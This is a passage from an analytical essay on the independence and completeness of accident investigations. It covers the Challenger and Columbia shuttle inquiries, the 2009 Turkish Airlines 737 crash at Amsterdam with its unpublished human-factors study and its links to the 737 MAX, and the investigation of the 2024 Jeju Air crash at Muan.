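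The engineers risked their jobs and their standing in the company. After McDonald and his colleague Roger Boisjoly testified, Thiokol took them off their previous work. Rogers protested, and the company later put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. The House committee praised the engineers' attempt to stop the launch but added that Thiokol could have asked for a new minimum temperature at any time in the preceding year.

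### Feynman's appendix

Feynman wanted to know whether the weaknesses behind the booster failure existed elsewhere in NASA. He spoke to engineers, read certification records and wrote up the results himself in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which became Appendix F of the commission's report. It begins with two estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000.

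If every flight carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one loss in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The two estimates then lead to very different expectations:

| | Risk of 1 in 100 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses in 100 flights | 1 | 0.001 |
| Chance of at least one loss in 100 flights | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights | 22% | 0.025% |

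Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. A loss by then was unlucky but unremarkable by the engineers' estimate of the risk, and a 1-in-4,000 event by the managers' estimate. The shuttle flew 135 missions before NASA retired it in 2011, and two were lost, or about 1 in 68. Two losses are too few to establish the true rate, particularly since NASA changed the design along the way, but they make the managers' estimate untenable.

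Engineers and managers were less neatly divided than the opening lines of the appendix suggest. For the main engines alone, engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman had collected some of these figures in informal interviews. His stronger evidence was the record of earlier rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. Great care might bring it below 1 in 100, he thought, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

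Feynman also showed how NASA had come to accept warning signs. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through its radius. Officials called this a safety factor of three because a ring failed in tests only when cut three times as deep. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which means the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

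The engines had a similar history. Under the original rule, NASA certified a part for only half the time that two test samples had run without failure. Cracks then appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which left no margin. Feynman praised the checking of the flight software, where he found no such decline, but noted that managers had suggested cutting back the tests.

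He offered two explanations for the managers' figure and did not choose between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success so that its funding would continue, or they may have believed the figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

Feynman had submitted his text early, hoping to influence the main report. Physics Today reported that several members disliked its tone, but others persuaded Rogers to publish it as an appendix. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, a much later account, says that Rogers tried to soften the text to protect NASA's budget and that Feynman threatened to resign. It also says Feynman recommended halting shuttle flights, which the appendix does not do, so Physics Today is the more reliable source. The commissioner Arthur Walker told the magazine that Rogers feared NASA would close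 ranks against a combative report. That is a defensible tactical reason for mild language, though it had the same effect as a wish to spare the agency.

The closing recommendation caused a separate dispute. A draft said that the commission "strongly recommends" continued support for NASA. Feynman at first refused to sign because the members had never discussed this. Rogers's side partly gave way, and the passage became a "concluding thought" urging the administration and the nation to keep supporting the agency. The commission had not examined whether NASA deserved its funding, so even the weaker endorsement went beyond its evidence.

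### What the commission left to others

The Rogers Commission traced the joint's problems back to 1977 and examined the launch decision, the safety staff and the flight schedule. In its preface, the commission said it had not understood its mandate to include budgetary matters or to supersede the work of Congress. It had been instructed to find the cause and prevent a repetition, which did not obviously rule out budgets, so this limit was partly the commission's own choice.

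NASA had planned 24 flights a year by 1990 but struggled to manage nine in 1985. In its chapter on the schedule, the Rogers Commission blamed NASA for not providing enough resources to meet its own timetable. The commission looked for outside pressure only on the decision to launch on the day of the accident. Everyone with a key role in that decision denied under oath that there had been any, and the commission found no evidence of it.

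NASA was also under longer-term pressure, some of it in writing. In August 1984 Reagan signed a directive ordering the agency to make the shuttle "fully operational and cost-effective" within four years. NASA's leaders had their own reasons to go along. James Beggs, the administrator until late 1985, told Trento and Trento that he had wanted a successful shuttle to win support for a space station. Their account depends heavily on Beggs and his rivals in the administration, who blamed one another, but here he was describing his own motive.

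The House Committee on Science and Technology addressed the omission in October 1986. It had held ten hearings with 60 witnesses and had full access to the commission's database. It concluded that pressure to fly 24 times a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches, and that "the Committee, the Congress, and the Administration" had helped create that pressure. Congress and the executive had decided that the shuttle should carry most of the Western world's payloads at a competitive price, and neither had understood how this would affect safety. The committee's admission is more credible because it went against its own interest, as it had authorised the shuttle's funds for years.

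The committee still blamed senior people at NASA and its contractors more than politicians. It called their years of poor technical decisions the fundamental problem and disagreed with the commission's emphasis on poor communication. It found that information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management and that nobody had proposed grounding the fleet.

A decade later the sociologist Diane Vaughan re-examined the commission's records, including its interview transcripts, for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers had treated each unexpected case of O-ring erosion as acceptable once a flight had survived it, and had then judged the next case by that standard. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. In her account, scarce money and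 an ambitious schedule, which Congress and the White House had helped to impose, had become so much a part of ordinary work that nobody needed to give an improper order. If she is right, replacing managers and changing who reports to whom would leave an important cause in place.

Feynman had also noted that nobody had studied the orbiter or the external tank for signs of declining standards, as investigators had done for the boosters, engines and electronics. In 2003 foam from the tank broke Columbia's wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it, much as it had accepted the eroded O-rings. A study in 1986 might have revealed this, though foam had caused far less alarm by then than the O-rings had.

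### A board of NASA's own making

After Challenger, NASA prepared a plan for investigating the next serious accident. It called for an outside board, with most seats reserved for holders of particular military and civilian safety posts. Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, named the panel within hours of Columbia's loss and appointed every member, according to BG Falcon Media's *NASA grants more independence to board investigating Columbia*. The chairman was Harold Gehman, a retired admiral who had helped lead the inquiry into the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*. The plan got investigators to work quickly, before evidence could disappear, but it also meant that NASA chose the people investigating it and wrote their charter.

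Sixteen members of the House Science Committee wrote to President Bush on 6 February asking for broader membership, a wider mandate and independence from NASA, on the model of the Rogers Commission. O'Keefe agreed the same day that Gehman could add members from outside. The next day Bart Gordon, one of the sixteen, called the changes "a step in the right direction" but insufficient, as SpaceRef's *Gordon Says Columbia Commission Changes Short of Goal* (2003) records.

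On 11 February O'Keefe amended the charter. He deleted the references to NASA oversight or review of the board's work, dropped the schedule and provided for public release of the report, according to *NASA adjusts independent panel after Congressional criticism* (2003). The new text also gave the board final authority over the NASA employees who helped it and let it use people from outside NASA, according to Fox News' *Rules Governing Columbia Investigative Board Changed to Reflect Independence From NASA*. O'Keefe described the changes as "an overabundance of caution" in a letter to Gehman quoted in the Indiana Daily Student's *NASA changes rules for shuttle investigation* (2003).

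Members of both parties were still dissatisfied at a joint hearing the next day. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, wanted written confirmation that the board did not need NASA's approval for how it worked. Others wanted the findings to go directly to the President and Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Panel Autonomy Avowed*. O'Keefe issued a second amendment to the board's charter that day. NASA's *Joint Congressional Hearing Results in Second Charter Amendment for Gehman Board* (2003) says the amendment removed any requirement, "either real or perceived", to coordinate with NASA or wait for its approval.

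On 18 February, SpaceRef's *Space Shuttle Accident Investigation Board Charter Amended* (2003) reported a further change that made it easier for the board to hire outside staff and experts. By then Gehman had added Sheila Widnall, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former Air Force secretary. Sally Ride, the space historian John Logsdon, the physicist Douglas Osheroff and a retired industrialist joined later, bringing the board to 13 members.

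The board still depended on NASA, which paid for the investigation and whose engineers ran many of the tests. But within three weeks of the accident, the board no longer had a deadline and could choose its own staff. Both changes affected the rest of the investigation. In the 60 days originally planned, the board could perhaps have shown that foam broke the wing, but it would have had little time to examine the history of the shuttle's budget.

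### From foam to budgets

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), investigators began by asking why NASA had kept flying when it knew that foam was coming off the tank, and why its managers had decided that the strike on Columbia was harmless although their engineers were worried. Neither question has a purely physical answer. Ride, who had also served on the Rogers Commission, noticed "echoes" of Challenger as the work went on. Vaughan testified to the board and then helped with its chapter comparing the two accidents.

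The board gave organisational causes the same weight as the foam. It described years of tight budgets, staff cuts and changing priorities, and a deadline for the International Space Station that NASA managers were determined to meet. It concluded that decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA's headquarters had created the strains that led to the accident. O'Keefe, the administrator who had appointed the board, had come to NASA from the White House budget office, so he was close to some of the decisions it criticised.

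Congress had partly invited this. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Senator John McCain said at the February hearing that lawmakers would have to examine how far "Congress and the Administration may have neglected the shuttle safety program". When Gehman presented the findings that September, the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) listed funding among the hearing's subjects. Even so, the board's formal recommendations were for NASA to carry out, so Congress and the White House could accept their share of the blame without having to report on what they had done about it.

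The Columbia accident is the best evidence that the omissions in the 1986 Rogers report mattered, but it doesn't prove that they did. The House committee had named the pressure from Congress and the administration within nine months of the Challenger accident, so by 2003 nobody in Washington could claim not to know about it. Yet budgets and schedules had strained the shuttle programme again. A wider Rogers report would have given the committee's finding more authority, but it could not have compelled later Congresses to pay for safety or accept fewer flights.

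### The private interviews

The Columbia board held public hearings, but it also conducted more than 200 formal interviews and promised witnesses that it would keep their private statements confidential. It made its civilian members federal employees on NASA's payroll, which exempted it from the law requiring advisory committees to meet in public. Critics in Congress and the press objected to both arrangements. They pointed out that the Rogers Commission had questioned managers in front of television cameras, while the public would now have to trust a NASA-funded board's account of what its witnesses had said.

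Gehman gave the usual reason, that employees would not speak frankly about their superiors under their own names. He added that military safety investigators had long worked this way.

The Challenger case gives him considerable support. McDonald first spoke up in a closed session, and he and Boisjoly suffered for their testimony once it was public. But the case also shows how secrecy can hinder later research. Vaughan could challenge the usual account of the launch decision because she could read what the commission's witnesses had said, and a researcher without the Columbia transcripts cannot test that board's account in the same way. Once the witnesses have retired, protecting them is a much weaker reason to withhold a transcript with the names removed.

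## The Turkish Airlines crash at Amsterdam and the study left unpublished

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people aboard. A false height reading led the aircraft's automatic throttle to cut engine power, and the pilots noticed too late how slowly they were flying. The independent Dutch Safety Board investigated with the help of an American team that included Boeing. It also commissioned a study of the crew's actions from Dekker, a safety researcher who had flown the 737 part-time. His *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) gave the aircraft's design more weight than the Board's final report did. The Board did not publish his study until 2020, after two crashes of a newer model, the 737 MAX.

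### A reading of minus eight feet

Flight 1951 from Istanbul was a training flight. The first officer, who had about 4,000 hours in the Turkish air force but was new to the 737, flew the aircraft from the right-hand seat. The captain instructed him from the left, and a third pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

A 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. The automatic throttle, or autothrottle, took its height from the left one and switched to the right only if the left one reported itself faulty. That morning the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and marked the reading as valid. Investigators never found out why. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes what followed:

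1. During the descent a landing-gear warning sounded several times, far too high for a landing. The captain said "radio altimeter", so he probably suspected that instrument.
2. Air traffic control brought the aircraft into line with the runway only 5.5 nautical miles out, at 2,000 feet. This left it above the normal descent path, so it had to lose height and speed at the same time.
3. When the crew began this descent, the autothrottle entered a mode called "retard flare", which idles the engines just before touchdown. The mode needs a height below 27 feet, and −8 met that condition. The pilots' displays showed only the word "RETARD".
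4. For more than a minute, idle power was what the crew wanted. Then, at about 750 feet, the speed fell below the 144 knots they had selected. The autopilot, which used the correct right-hand altimeter, kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path. The pilots were busy with the landing checklist.
5. After 24 seconds, at about 460 feet, the control columns shook to warn of a stall, in which the wings lose their lift. The first officer apparently pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle.
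6. The levers reached full power nine seconds after the warning. The aircraft had already stalled, with about 350 feet left. A stalled 737 needs 500 to 800 feet to recover.

The aircraft hit a field 1.5 kilometres from the runway. The crash killed the three pilots, a member of the cabin crew and five passengers.

The crew could have avoided the crash by abandoning the approach at 1,000 feet. Turkish Airlines required pilots to do so in poor visibility if the aircraft was not fully ready to land at that height. The engines were idling, the speed was too high and nobody had completed the checklist, but the captain continued.

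### What Boeing knew before the crash

Turkish Airlines had complained to Boeing about false readings since 2001, and other airlines had the same trouble. They treated it as a maintenance problem. Mechanics changed antennas and fitted gaskets to keep out moisture, but the false readings continued.

In January 2004 Boeing added a warning to a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure. If a radio altimeter was not working, crews were not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing. Boeing issued no such instruction for an altimeter that failed in flight. That June, Boeing's Safety Review Board considered two incidents from 2003 in which altimeter readings of −7 and −8 feet had set off the retard flare mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided this was not a safety problem. It thought the fault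 very unlikely below 500 feet and expected pilots to notice and recover in time.

Pilots reported few of the false height readings, so Boeing's figures made the fault look rare. Boeing received about 13,000 reports a year on this generation of 737, and by July 2009 it had counted only 12 in which a false height had set off the retard flare mode. But data from the crashed aircraft showed 148 false readings in 1,143 flights over ten months. Its flight recorder also contained two earlier cases of the retard flare mode activating in the air, which the crews had not entered in the technical log.

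The Dutch Safety Board also questioned how the industry calculated the risk. The usual method divides the number of faults by all the hours flown, but this fault could idle the engines only during an approach. The Board suggested dividing by the time exposed to the hazard instead. If an approach takes six minutes of a three-hour flight, that makes the rate 30 times as high.

Three years before the accident, engineers had already seen the value of comparing the two altimeters. From 2006, new 737s came with software that did this and blocked the retard flare mode if the readings differed by more than 20 feet, though in later tests it sometimes failed to prevent the unwanted mode. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had another company's autothrottle and could not use the software.

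On 2 March 2009, five days after the crash, Boeing's Safety Review Board concluded that there was a safety issue. It had examined essentially the same fault in 2004. The earlier decision had depended on the assumption that a trained crew would notice the fault, and the crash proved that one could miss it.

### The manufacturer's part in an investigation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating air accidents. The country where the accident happens leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, may each appoint an accredited representative, who can see the evidence and bring technical advisers, often from the manufacturer.

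Joe Sedor led the American team investigating the crash of Flight 1951, according to a January 2020 *New York Times* investigation carried by the NZ Herald. He worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. His team included Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that had certified the aircraft.

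The country leading the investigation sends a draft report to the other countries involved and normally gives them 60 days to comment. It must either include the substance of a comment in the report or, if the commenting country wishes, print the comment as an appendix. A board that disagrees with a manufacturer can therefore keep its own text, but it may have to publish a rebuttal alongside it.

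The NTSB has a similar arrangement in the United States. It admits airlines, manufacturers and unions to investigations as parties, and their specialists work under its investigators. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The NTSB writes the analysis itself, but parties can submit proposed findings.

The Amsterdam investigation shows why safety boards depend on the manufacturer's knowledge. The Dutch investigators used Boeing's documentation to read the flight data recorder, and Boeing's test flights showed how much height a stalled 737 loses. But Boeing also supplied the counts of earlier faults, which were the main evidence that the problem was rare.

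In 1999 the research organisation RAND studied the NTSB at the agency's request. It warned that the companies most useful as parties are often the likely defendants in lawsuits over the same crash, which gives them a reason to influence the findings. RAND recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts, for example from universities and government laboratories, but did not propose excluding the companies.

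The NTSB can punish a party to an investigation that breaks its rules. In June 2024 it sanctioned Boeing for giving journalists unpublished information about a 737 MAX that had lost a panel in flight that January. Boeing lost access to the NTSB's investigative information and the right to question other participants at a hearing. It remained a party, which suggests how hard it is to investigate an aircraft without its maker. The sanction was for breaching confidentiality, which is easier to prove than an attempt to influence findings, and a company breaks no rule by arguing for a milder report in its comments on a draft.

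### Three accounts of the same accident

Dekker finished his study in July 2009, ten months before the Board published its report. He asked why the crew's actions had made sense to them at the time. In his account, the pilots knew the left altimeter was faulty and believed they had protected themselves from it by flying with the right-hand autopilot and flight computer. They could not have learned from Boeing's manuals or training that the autothrottle still depended on the left altimeter.

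Dekker also explained why three pilots could miss the falling speed. The aircraft slowed down as they wanted but then kept slowing, while the display showed a word consistent with what they had asked for. Automation usually surprises a crew by doing something unexpected, but here the crew had to notice that something had not happened, which research on pilots suggests is very difficult.

The American comments are the second text. The third is the Board's final report of May 2010.

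| | Dekker's study | American comments on the draft | The Board's final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | One part of the automation was landing while another was flying, and a single failure could cause this | Boeing had identified no "unacceptable risk", so the older aircraft had not needed new software | The analysis calls the autothrottle design unsafe, but the main conclusion mentions no design decision |
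| Earlier faults | Absent from the 14 findings | The draft described Boeing's safety procedures wrongly and incompletely | Boeing and the FAA had known of the altimeter problems for years and could have recognised the danger |
| What pilots were told | Manuals and training left them with a false picture of the system | Boeing had given crews "appropriate guidance" | The crew could not have known what the faulty altimeter would do |
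| What the pilots did | The automation surprised them, and they noticed too late to recover | The draft had not "properly emphasised" some of their errors; the aircraft was "easily recoverable" | They should have abandoned the approach, missed the loss of speed and carried out the recovery wrongly |

The Board's report was tougher than Dekker's findings in one respect, because it documented what Boeing had known. Dekker studied the flight crew and explained how the design misled the pilots, but his findings do not include the earlier incidents or mention that Boeing had considered the same fault in 2004.

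The Board also used more of Dekker's work than its critics suggest. Dekker told the *New York Times* that it had included about a page's worth, but several sections of the report follow his reasoning closely, including those on pilots' faulty mental models, the difficulty of noticing that something has not changed, and the design of the speed display. The Board states in the opening pages that the crew could not have known that the autothrottle was using the false height.

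The two texts differ more on the pilots. Dekker found no persuasive evidence that the crew had rushed the approach. The Board thought the crew were working under pressure, and it criticised them for hardly discussing the faulty altimeter. Both agreed that the voice recording did not prove a breakdown in cooperation. Dekker had deliberately set aside what the crew should have done, because that doesn't explain what they did. This is a good way to find out why a mistake seemed reasonable, but it can't settle how much the mistake contributed to the crash. The Board's simulator tests are better evidence of that. They showed that applying full power immediately after the stall warning would have saved the aircraft, which supports the Americans' claim that the crew could have recovered.

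The tests support only part of the American case, however. "Easily recoverable" fairly describes the aircraft, but it describes the crew's situation less well. Boeing's recovery procedure did not tell pilots to disconnect the autothrottle first, and on this flight the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle when the crew most needed thrust. The Dutch Safety Board called the procedure's guidance on the autothrottle unclear and insufficient.

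### What the Board altered

The comments from all the organisations involved fill nearly 80 pages of the Board's report, almost as many as the report itself. They refer to passages that the Board later removed, so an outsider can reconstruct parts of the draft. The *New York Times* did this and found several changes that followed American objections.

- The draft called it "remarkable" that Boeing had left airlines with no way to get the comparison software for some older aircraft. The Americans objected, and GE Aviation, which had bought the maker of the older autothrottle computers, asked the Board to delete or change the sentence. The Board removed it.
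- The draft cited research on how automation confuses pilots, including work by "Boeing itself". The Americans said that this misrepresented the results. The Board dropped the reference to Boeing.
- The Board replaced its description of Boeing's safety procedures with one written by the Americans, without saying who had written it.
- It added that the captain could have used the failed approach to teach the first officer a lesson.
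- It kept its criticism of Boeing for not warning pilots but softened some of the wording.

These changes differ in importance. The final report still says that the older aircraft could not use the software, but it omits the Board's judgement on this. The Americans' reason for that deletion was weak, because they relied on Boeing's finding of no unacceptable risk, while the Board itself held that Boeing should have seen a safety problem in 2004. The final report also still cites studies by American, British and Australian aviation authorities, but it no longer suggests that Boeing's own researchers had known about the difficulty.

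The unattributed description of Boeing's procedures is harder to defend. Boeing probably knew its own procedures best, but readers naturally take an unattributed passage for the Board's finding. They could have judged the passage better if the Board had said it came from a team that included Boeing and the FAA, both of which the report criticised.

The final report also describes Boeing's responsibility in two ways. In the technical analysis, on page 50, the Dutch Safety Board wrote that the false signals and "the unsafe autothrottle design" should have led to the conclusion in 2004 that there was a safety problem. In the opening pages and the list of conclusions, it wrote only that Boeing "could have" recognised the danger. The main conclusion names the altimeter, air traffic control and the crew. The comments that the newspaper describes do not explain this difference, which may have nothing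 to do with American pressure. But most people read a report's conclusions and not its technical analysis, so they saw the milder version.

The public presentation was milder still. In its online summary, the Dutch Safety Board (2010) said that Boeing might have acted sooner if pilots had reported more faults, but did not mention the 2004 review or the gap in the manuals. At the press conference, the chairman, Pieter van Vollenhoven, said that the pilots could have prevented the accident. In July 2010, the journal of the Flight Safety Foundation summarised the causes as air traffic control's handling of the flight, the altimeter fault and the crew's departures from procedure.

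The deletion after an American objection is good evidence that the comments had an effect, but not that the Board acted against its own judgement. DutchNews' *Dutch investigators ‘played down’ design flaws after 2009 Boeing crash* reports that Van Vollenhoven denied any undue influence and said that the Board often came under pressure but that this did not affect its reports. The Board had criticised other influential parties, including Dutch air traffic control, which had been breaking its own rules on more than half of the approaches to that runway. The Board also set its own scope, deciding in principle soon after the crash not to examine how the Turkish regulator supervised the airline. It later said that nothing in its findings about the airline gave it reason to reconsider.

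### How the study came out

The Board had planned to publish Dekker's study and then changed its mind, according to Dekker and another person who spoke to the *New York Times*. Sara Vernooij, a spokeswoman for the Board, said it regarded the study as confidential and did not usually publish its experts' work. She said the Board alone had made the decision and had used the parts it considered relevant.

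Nobody has produced evidence that Boeing or the NTSB asked the Board to withhold the study. But the Board's stated reason, a general custom of not publishing expert studies, does not explain what harm publishing this one would have done. Confidentiality often protects the crew's recorded conversations, which Dekker quotes, but the Board had already printed a transcript of the relevant ones in its own report.

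The study was never completely secret. In February 2011, xetroV, Machinbird and Piltdown Man (2011) were already sharing and discussing it on PPRuNe, an internet forum for pilots. According to a post in *Turkish Airlines B737 crashes in Schiphol Amsterdam*, a thread on a Belgian aviation forum, the study was officially published only in response to the January 2020 article.

Publication also let readers check the newspaper's report that Dekker had accused Boeing of deflecting attention from its own mistakes with "hardly credible" statements. In the passage alf5071h quoted in *NYT*, a later PPRuNe thread, those words describe Boeing's reminder after the crash, aimed only at pilots, to monitor their instruments carefully. Dekker thought three decades of research had shown that such advice helps little when automation fails in subtle ways. His summary adds that the reminder left "a single-failure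 pathway in place".

Sedor told the newspaper that it was not unusual for a board to change its report after comments, or for American officials to submit theirs jointly with Boeing. Boeing called such cooperation "typical and critical to successful investigations". Joris Melkert, an aviation expert at Delft University, agreed that the practice was normal and told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that he did not believe Boeing had influenced the Board. The practice is customary, as they say, but if manufacturers routinely comment on criticism of themselves, they could also routinely influence the reports. Readers can judge that influence only where the board publishes the comments, as this one did.

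### The link to the 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down after a false reading from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the airflow.

| | Flight 1951 | The 737 MAX accidents |
|---|---|---|
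| False reading | One of two radio altimeters | One of two angle-of-attack sensors |
| What the automation did | Idled the engines | Pushed the nose down |
| When | On the approach | Soon after take-off |
| What Boeing had not told pilots | That the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter | Before the first accident, that MCAS existed |
| Later remedy | Software that compares both altimeters | Software that compares both sensors |

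In both designs, Boeing let a single sensor trigger a powerful command, although the aircraft carried two, and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. These similarities matter more than the fact that both aircraft were 737s because they concern how Boeing judged risk.

Boeing replied, also correctly, that the accidents involved "fundamentally different system inputs and phases of flight". The Amsterdam crew failed to notice automation that was doing what they expected, whereas the MAX crews had to deal with an aircraft that was pitching down against their wishes. Better protection against one problem would not necessarily have solved the other. Sedor, who was also overseeing the NTSB's work on the MAX accidents, acknowledged that reliance on a single sensor had contributed in both cases but warned against reducing complex accidents to that single factor.

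David Woods, a professor at Ohio State University who has advised the FAA, told the *New York Times* that the Amsterdam crash should have dissuaded Boeing from using a similar design again. Instead, he said, "the issue got buried". Woods supervised Dekker's doctorate, and two of the other experts who supported the study had been Dekker's students, so they were not independent judges of it. A senior FAA official, who spoke anonymously, also praised the study and saw the same similarities.

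Publishing the study in 2010 probably would not have changed the MAX by itself. Boeing already knew which altimeter its autothrottle used. It had reviewed the fault in 2004 and taken part in the Dutch investigation. The FAA, which Boeing routinely invited to its safety review meetings, had known of the altimeter problems for years. Anyone else could read about the autothrottle's dependence on the left altimeter in the Board's report, and the study was circulating online months before Boeing launched the MAX in August 2011.

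The Board's recommendations may have been the greater lost opportunity. The 11 recommendations covered the reliability of the altimeter, the autothrottle's response to false heights, stall training, fault reporting and air traffic control. The Board did not recommend that Boeing tell pilots which altimeter the autothrottle used, although it had criticised that gap. Nor did it recommend that Boeing or the FAA look for other systems that could act on a single false reading. The FAA later required airlines to install comparison software in the older aircraft, but this addressed only one fault in one system. In Rasmussen's terms, the investigation had reached a cause with an available cure, and its design proposals went little further.

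Dekker's summary touched on the wider problem by criticising any remedy that relied on pilots to catch a single failure. If the Board had published it with the final report, airlines and pilots' unions could have cited an official document when they asked Boeing about its next aircraft. But they might not have known what to ask, since Boeing didn't tell pilots about MCAS, and the FAA could have dismissed a general warning based on a crash that involved a different sensor. The FAA declined to tell the newspaper whether it had considered the lessons of the Amsterdam crash when it approved the MAX in 2017.

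## Government investigators and government faults at Muan and Washington

In December 2024 a Jeju Air jet hit a concrete structure at Muan airport in South Korea, killing 179 people. A month later an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67. Government bodies had helped create the danger in both places. South Korea's accident board was part of the ministry responsible for the structure, and its findings about the structure became public only after members of parliament obtained them. The American board was independent of the aviation regulator and openly blamed it within a year, but could not force it to make the changes the board wanted.

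### The mound beyond the runway

Flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800 from Bangkok with 181 people aboard, was approaching Muan on the morning of 29 December when the pilots saw a large flock of birds and abandoned the landing. Seconds later the aircraft hit the birds. The pilots came back and landed without the landing gear. The aircraft slid on its belly off the end of the runway, struck a concrete mound and burst into flames. The only survivors were two flight attendants.

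The mound supported the localizer, an antenna that helps pilots line up with the runway. It stood 199 metres beyond the runway's end. Immediately after the crash, the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport said this was legal because the rules required a distance of only 150 metres. But the ministry's own 2003 safety standards required any such structure within 240 metres to be frangible, meaning that it breaks on impact. The ministry replied that the standards had taken effect only in 2010, three years after the airport opened.

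This defence does not cover the 2020 upgrade of the installation by the ministry and the state-run Korea Airports Corporation. The tender included a request for a review of ways to make it frangible, yet the concrete stayed, and the meeting records show no objection, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Transport Ministry admits navigation structure involved in fatal Jeju Air crash* (2026). In January 2026 the ministry told parliament that the localizer had not met the standards and that the upgrade should have corrected this.

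A simulation that the accident board commissioned from the Computational Structural Engineering Institute of Korea indicated that everyone aboard would probably have survived if the mound had not been there, and that a frangible structure would have caused no serious injuries. The Korea Herald's *Land Ministry admits safety lapse in Jeju Air crash* reports that the aircraft would have slid about 630 metres before stopping, while KBS World's *Crash de Jeju Air* gives 770. The simulation can't prove that nobody would have died, but it made the mound at least as important to the investigation as the bird strike.

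The mistake extended beyond Muan. AVweb's *Audit Ties Noncompliant Airport Structures To Jeju Air Crash* reports that state auditors later found 14 localizer installations at eight airports that were not frangible. Permits and inspections had wrongly certified them as frangible for up to 22 years.

### The dispute over the engines

The Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board belonged to the same ministry but, like New Zealand's chief inspector at the time of the Erebus crash, was supposed to work independently of it. Many people doubted that it could. Ten days after the Muan crash, two members of parliament introduced bills to move the board to the Prime Minister's office, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Democratic Party Proposes 'Self-Investigation Prevention Act' for Muan Passenger Plane Disaster*.

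In July 2025 the board was about to announce that the pilots had shut down the left engine although the right one had suffered more damage. Critics accused it of trying to blame the pilots. The reporters 전 and 이, in *안되겠다" 직후 '퍼벅'…75초 조종실 대화엔*, later obtained the board's unpublished interim report for the broadcaster SBS. It ran to 181 pages and included the last recorded exchanges in the cockpit:

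| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:58:18 | The captain decides not to land |
| 8:58:26 | The voice recorder picks up the sound of birds hitting the aircraft |
| 8:58:35 | The captain says the damage is serious, and the pilots begin the emergency procedure |
| 8:58:50 | Both flight recorders stop, just after the left engine shuts down |
| 8:58:56 | The pilots send a mayday call |
| About 9:02 | The aircraft hits the mound |

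The pilots had 24 seconds between the bird strike and the shutdown. The interim report confirmed that the left engine had less internal damage than the right, but put off the question of why the pilots chose to shut down the left one. It also did not explain why both recorders lost power, although either engine's generator should have been able to supply them, or why the aircraft then sank to about 50 metres. An aviation academic told SBS that it was unreasonable to say the crew had shut down a sound engine. The pilots had checked it repeatedly and followed the procedure together, and nobody had yet tested their decision in a simulator.

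The board's statement about the engines may well be accurate, but it does more to explain why the aircraft landed as it did than why a survivable landing killed nearly all the passengers. An announcement confined to the engines would have directed attention to two dead pilots and away from the ministry. The board could not have used the simulation of the mound before August, when it was ready, but it then withheld the simulation despite requests from the victims' families.

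The families said that the board had used international rules as a shield to withhold important material, according to 오마이뉴스's *항철위 국무조정실 이관에... 유가족들 "이제는 성역 없는 진상규명 필요*. Those rules give good reasons for protecting cockpit recordings and witness statements, but less convincing ones for withholding a finished model of a concrete mound from the relatives of people who died there.

The board had planned to present its interim report at a public hearing in December 2025. It cancelled the hearing after critics objected that it was investigating its own ministry and that journalists would not be able to ask questions. In the unpublished report, the board had stated plainly that the mound did not meet the standards, and it had included the simulation. The ministry's own investigators had therefore reached the finding that most embarrassed the ministry. Widespread distrust of the board kept it from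 presenting this finding at the hearing, and the critics' objections helped to delay the evidence they wanted.

### Inquiries from outside the board

On 22 December 2025, parliament set up an inquiry by 18 of its members. According to The Kathmandu Post's *South Korea parliament passes bill to launch probe* (2025), they were to examine the birds, the aircraft and the mound, and whether government agencies had concealed or played down any of the official investigation's findings. Within three weeks, members had released the ministry's admission and the simulation, and SBS had obtained the interim report. One of the members, Kim Eun-hye, said the inquiry would also ask how the mound came to be built, since it was not in the airport's original 1999 plans.

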